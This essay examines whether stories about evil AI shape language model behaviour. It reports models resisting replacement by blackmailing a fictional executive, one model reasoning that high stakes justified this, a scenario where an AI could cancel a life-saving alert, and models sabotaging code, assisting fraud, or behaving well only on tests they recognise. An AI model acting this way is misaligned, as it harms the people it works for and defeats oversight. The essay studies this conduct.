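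These changes would weaken the story. If the Thronglets plainly felt nothing, Lump would only have been playing roughly with a game, and Cameron would have killed him over it. Brooker's riff on what people do to *The Sims* works best while the audience is unsure whether the Thronglets can feel. He could have kept that uncertainty by cutting Colin's announcement that the creatures are alive and leaving viewers to wonder about the chirping.

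A story's distance from present-day technology protects it less reliably from being taken as a claim than Chiang's list might suggest. *The Murderbot Diaries* is set in the far future, among spaceships and corporate-owned planets, and its hero is partly made of human tissue. An interviewer still asked Wells whether ChatGPT should count as a person.

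## Language models as readers of stories about AI

Wells suspects that fictional machines influence what people believe about real ones. Fiction may also affect the machines directly, because the training text of language models includes novels, film scripts and plot summaries. In May 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, suggested that writing about evil AI was part of the reason Claude had blackmailed a fictional executive in a test. The company's experiments had tested whether stories about good AI would make Claude behave better, not whether writing about evil AI had led to the blackmail. Many headlines still treated the suggestion as a discovery.

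### Learning a plot without believing it

Suppose that a model learning to predict text in pretraining meets many stories in which a computer finds out that people plan to switch it off. If the computer usually resists, as HAL does, the model learns that resistance is a likely continuation of such an opening. The model can learn this without believing that the computer exists, or believing anything at all. The studies of human readers counted a story as having an effect if it changed someone's beliefs, but a story can affect a model just by changing how it tends to continue a text.

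The habit can matter outside fiction because people also use models for practical tasks by giving them text to continue. If the text describes an AI that has an email account and is about to lose its job, the model may continue it with an email that the software really sends.

Developers normally change such habits after pretraining by rewarding the model for behaving as a helpful assistant. But if the model is in a situation unlike any in this later training, it may continue the familiar plot from stories about AI.

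"Misalignment" is an AI system's pursuit of aims its developers did not intend, and "self-fulfilling misalignment" is the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to produce it. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a harmless example of a model adopting behavior described in its training text. Researchers trained a model on sentences stating that the chatbot Pangolin answers in German and that the company Latent makes Pangolin. When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

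It is less certain that anything like this explains serious misbehaviour. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who studies the idea, told Transformer before Anthropic's announcement that it was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He has noticed that misbehaving models often do what people had predicted online. The predictions may have helped cause the behaviour, they may simply have been correct, or researchers may find only the kinds of misbehaviour they look for.

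### Kyle Johnson's inbox

Anthropic first reported blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic had the model work for an invented company, where it read emails saying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair.

A later study tested 16 models from several companies in similar scenarios. In the best-known one, the blackmail victim is Kyle Johnson, an executive at a made-up firm called Summit Bridge. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, the executive is trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the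 AI can cancel the alert that would bring help. *Claude is HAL*, a blog post about the study, suggests that a better name for him would have been Dave, the name of the astronaut in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

These percentages don't measure how often models blackmail people in ordinary use, and Anthropic says it has never seen Claude do so. The testers gave the model a goal, a threat to that goal, a secret and an email account. A human reader would expect a secret introduced so conveniently to matter later, and a model trained on stories might continue the text by using it.

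The models' written reasoning doesn't mention stories. One model, whose goal was to serve American interests, reasoned that it couldn't do so once Anthropic's fictional company had shut it down. It admitted that using the affair could count as blackmail, but decided that the stakes were high enough. This reasoning is close to Garland's reading of HAL. The model may have worked it out from its goal, or it may have reproduced a line of thought common among fictional machines.

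### A gap in the safety training

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, a technical post on Anthropic's research blog, considered three explanations for the blackmail:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was accidentally encouraging it.
- Training for other purposes, such as making Claude more capable, had produced bad habits that carried over.
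- The safety training had a gap, so Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

Anthropic's researchers now think a gap in Claude 4's safety training was largely responsible for the model's attempts at blackmail in a test. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations with a user, in which the model had no tools. That had worked well for a chatbot, but the test put the model in charge of an email account.

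Some of the evidence comes from continuing the safety training on a smaller model. Its rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and then levelled off. If the training had been rewarding blackmail, the rate should have risen. This is a good reason to reject the first explanation but a weaker reason to reject the second, because the run concentrated on safety and left out most of the training that improves skills such as programming.

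Kutasov and colleagues also changed the AI's name in a test where the model could sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude", though the rate was still quite high under its own name. They infer that the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, and that with another name it departs from the character its safety training had created.

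The name test suggests that Claude's good behaviour depends partly on its playing Claude. The test doesn't show where the bad behaviour comes from when the model plays someone else. Pretraining data includes many stories about rebellious computers, but also many about employees who fight dismissal and spouses who pay to keep an affair quiet.

### Stories about good machines

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change what the model expected of AI characters in general. They used Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave. They showed it to a model that had only been pretrained, and had that model write stories about a superintelligent AI that lives up to it. They then trained a similar model on 14 million tokens of these stories, perhaps ten million words, followed by ordinary chat transcripts. This model misbehaved significantly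 less than one trained only on the transcripts, although the stories were not about blackmail or anything else in the tests.

A larger collection combined such stories with other documents about the constitution, written to look like the blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts found online. With this collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The drop can't be attributed to the stories alone, since the other documents also described an AI behaving well. The effect of the stories is clearer in an experiment in which the researchers added about 12,000 of them to the documents they already had. That reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of between 1.3 and 3.

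The 12,000 stories portray an AI with what Kutasov and colleagues call good "mental health". It sets boundaries, copes with self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, and the narrator describes its thoughts and emotions. The researchers chose narration because it can show the reasons for an action as well as the action. Many plots consist only of awkward exchanges with users. The researchers don't know whether the psychology matters or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

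This method makes it harder to judge whether Claude is conscious. If developers train a model on stories that describe an AI's inner calm, the model's later reports of feeling calm are even weaker evidence that it feels anything.

### Advice instead of stories

The researchers also got excellent results without stories. They wrote a set of conversations in which a user with a difficult ethical problem asks Claude for advice. In one, the security architect of a power grid wants automated defences to act more often without human approval and asks what limit to set. Claude discusses the risks at length but says the people responsible for the grid should choose the limit. The users and their problems are invented, but no AI is in danger and nobody threatens to replace Claude.

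Training Claude Sonnet 4 on three million tokens of this advice reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) from 22% to about 1%. Training it instead on about 10,000 close imitations of the tests, in which an AI refused to misbehave, reduced the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when these examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for refusing.

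The fall from 65% to 19% and the fall from 22% to 1% come from different models and tests, so they don't show that advice works better than stories. Both show that more training can reduce blackmail, but neither shows what caused it. Many people concluded from the experiments that bad stories must have caused blackmail because good stories reduce it. The advice result weakens that argument, since the same reasoning would imply that a shortage of conversations about power grids caused it.

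Anthropic reports that newer Claude models never blackmail anyone in this test. According to Silicon Canals (2026), a footnote qualifies the claim: Claude Sonnet 4.5 still blackmailed someone in under 1% of runs, and later models may have seen descriptions of the test in pretraining. A model that recognises the test might behave well for that reason alone.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) have since reported other failures in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. Recent models from several companies sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. Most of these failures resemble office misconduct more than a robot uprising. If pretraining contributed to them, stories about dishonest employees may have influenced the models as much as stories about rogue AIs such as HAL.

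### From a technical post to a headline

Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" got its expectations of AI characters from science fiction, where machines often behave worse than Anthropic wants Claude to. They are right to hedge, since none of their experiments removed those stories or added more.

Anthropic's shorter public post, *Teaching Claude why*, omits science fiction. It reduces the three explanations to two: later training encouraged the behaviour, or the behaviour came from the pretrained model and later training failed to discourage it. The post favours the second. On X, Anthropic was more specific, saying it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*. Such text would include forum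 posts, news reports and research papers as well as fiction.

Journalists mostly followed the post on X, and many narrowed "internet text" to stories. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, reported in Euronews that the company thought fictional stories online were the reason for the attempts. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) also has a dramatic headline, but its opening paragraphs quote the qualifier "most likely". IFLScience went furthest and blamed "science fiction writers".

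The Next Web also misdescribed the remedy. Anthropic's researchers kept the kinds of threat Claude faced in the test out of their new stories, but The Next Web reported that the AI characters face such threats and choose differently. The exclusion is why the result is interesting, since a model's good behavior in a test shows much less if the model was trained on stories about the same kinds of situation.

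On 3 October 2026 Silicon Canals corrected an article that had presented internet science fiction as the proven cause of the blackmail. The corrected version says that Anthropic's work did not isolate novels or online writers as the source, nor did it rule out other explanations.

### Removing the villains

To test whether stories about villainous AI make models worse, researchers would have to train several models from scratch on text that differs only in those stories. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came fairly close to this in *Alignment Pretraining*, a few months before Anthropic's announcement. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens of text.

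One model trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, including fictional villains such as HAL, and replaced about 9% of the pretraining documents as a result. The remaining two trained on ordinary text plus documents that other AI systems had written for the purpose, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AIs in risky situations, behaving badly for one model and well for the other. Some were science-fiction passages or film plots, and others imitated research papers, news articles, lectures and textbooks.

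The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations with a choice of two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The extra documents dealt with situations like 2,671 of these. The researchers kept the other 1,503 separate to see whether any effect would spread to other kinds of situations.

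| Training text about AI | Bad choices, situations covered by the extra documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would make the bad choice half the time, so the rise from 45% to 51% is a move from slightly better than chance to about chance. The documents about good behaviour had a much larger effect, and only their effect extended to the other situations.

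The filtered model is the best evidence so far that training on ordinary writing about AI makes models behave worse. But the filter also removed news, research and stories about friendly robots, so the result doesn't show how much of the harm came from fiction, or from stories about AI villains.

The researchers then gave all four models the same further training to act as assistants. When they also prompted the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on extra examples of good behaviour. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model familiar with bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. But when they added such documents only near the end of pretraining,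 the harm lasted. The effect of villainous portrayals on a model may therefore depend on when in training they appear.

These were small models by current standards, and they answered multiple-choice questions instead of running an email account. Training each one took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, so the researchers couldn't repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance. They leave open whether the effects would persist under the longer and more varied training that large companies use.

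### Whether the writers are to blame

*Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online* (Thubron, 2026) reports that Elon Musk responded to the announcement by asking on X whether "Yud" was to blame, meaning Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for warning that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Musk, who had also warned about AI before starting an AI company, added, "Maybe me too." The exchange was at least partly a joke, but other people have asked writers in earnest to stop describing dangerous AI in case it makes the danger real.

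The AI Futures Project has heard this concern about *AI 2027*, its detailed scenario of how AI could escape human control. (One of the passages Tice and colleagues used to write their questions comes from the scenario.) Before Anthropic's announcement, the AI Futures Project argued in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that later training influences a model's values much more than pretraining does. Claude behaves mostly like the assistant its developers trained, not like the Terminator. Its unwanted habits, such as flattery, usually come from what this later training rewarded.

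The group also discusses an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on invented documents claiming that Claude constantly cheats at its tasks. The model did cheat more, but even simple further training removed most of the effect. This supports the group's argument where further training has been thorough. The blackmail test matters because Claude's training had not been thorough there, so the argument has little bearing on it.

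A science-fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article made a more basic objection. The writer argued that machines in stories resist being switched off for a good reason, since a machine that is off can't achieve anything, and that a clever enough real machine would reach the same conclusion without having read the stories. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critical post on the company's thinking, makes a similar criticism, that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives science fiction about rebellious AI more attention than these older arguments. ("Hyperstition" means a fiction that helps to make itself true.) The results from Tice's filtered model count slightly against the writer, because removing text about AI changed what the model chose. But the objection is about cleverer models, and one that small can't reason far about its own interests.

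Even if stories do contribute to how a model behaves, their writers aren't necessarily at fault. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, accepts that Claude behaves like the AIs it has read about and compares this to a failure in parenting, as if people told toddlers about little except humanity's worst decisions. But parents choose their children's bedtime stories, as developers choose a model's training data. Clarke wrote *2001* for people, decades before anybody could train a language model on it. The developers decided to include such books and what to teach the model afterwards.

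Developers, unlike novelists, can also filter these stories out of training data, label them as examples of bad behaviour, or add better ones. A single author who stopped writing about dangerous machines would make almost no difference because, as the AI Futures Project points out, one more story adds very little to what is already there. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that these stories reveal more about people than about language models. Readers would lose that insight if writers censored themselves to improve training data.

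Cheerful stories without any danger may not be the best replacement either. In many of the documents that worked well for Tice and colleagues, the AI considers doing something harmful and then decides against it. A writer could build a plot around a fictional machine that faces the same temptation.

The case for responsibility is stronger when the writer and the developer are the same company. Transformer quotes a report in which Anthropic says that Claude 4, during its training, sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from the company's own research. Anthropic thinks this probably happened because the model had trained on published transcripts of those experiments. The company needed extra measures to remove the behaviour. It could have kept the transcripts out of the training data.
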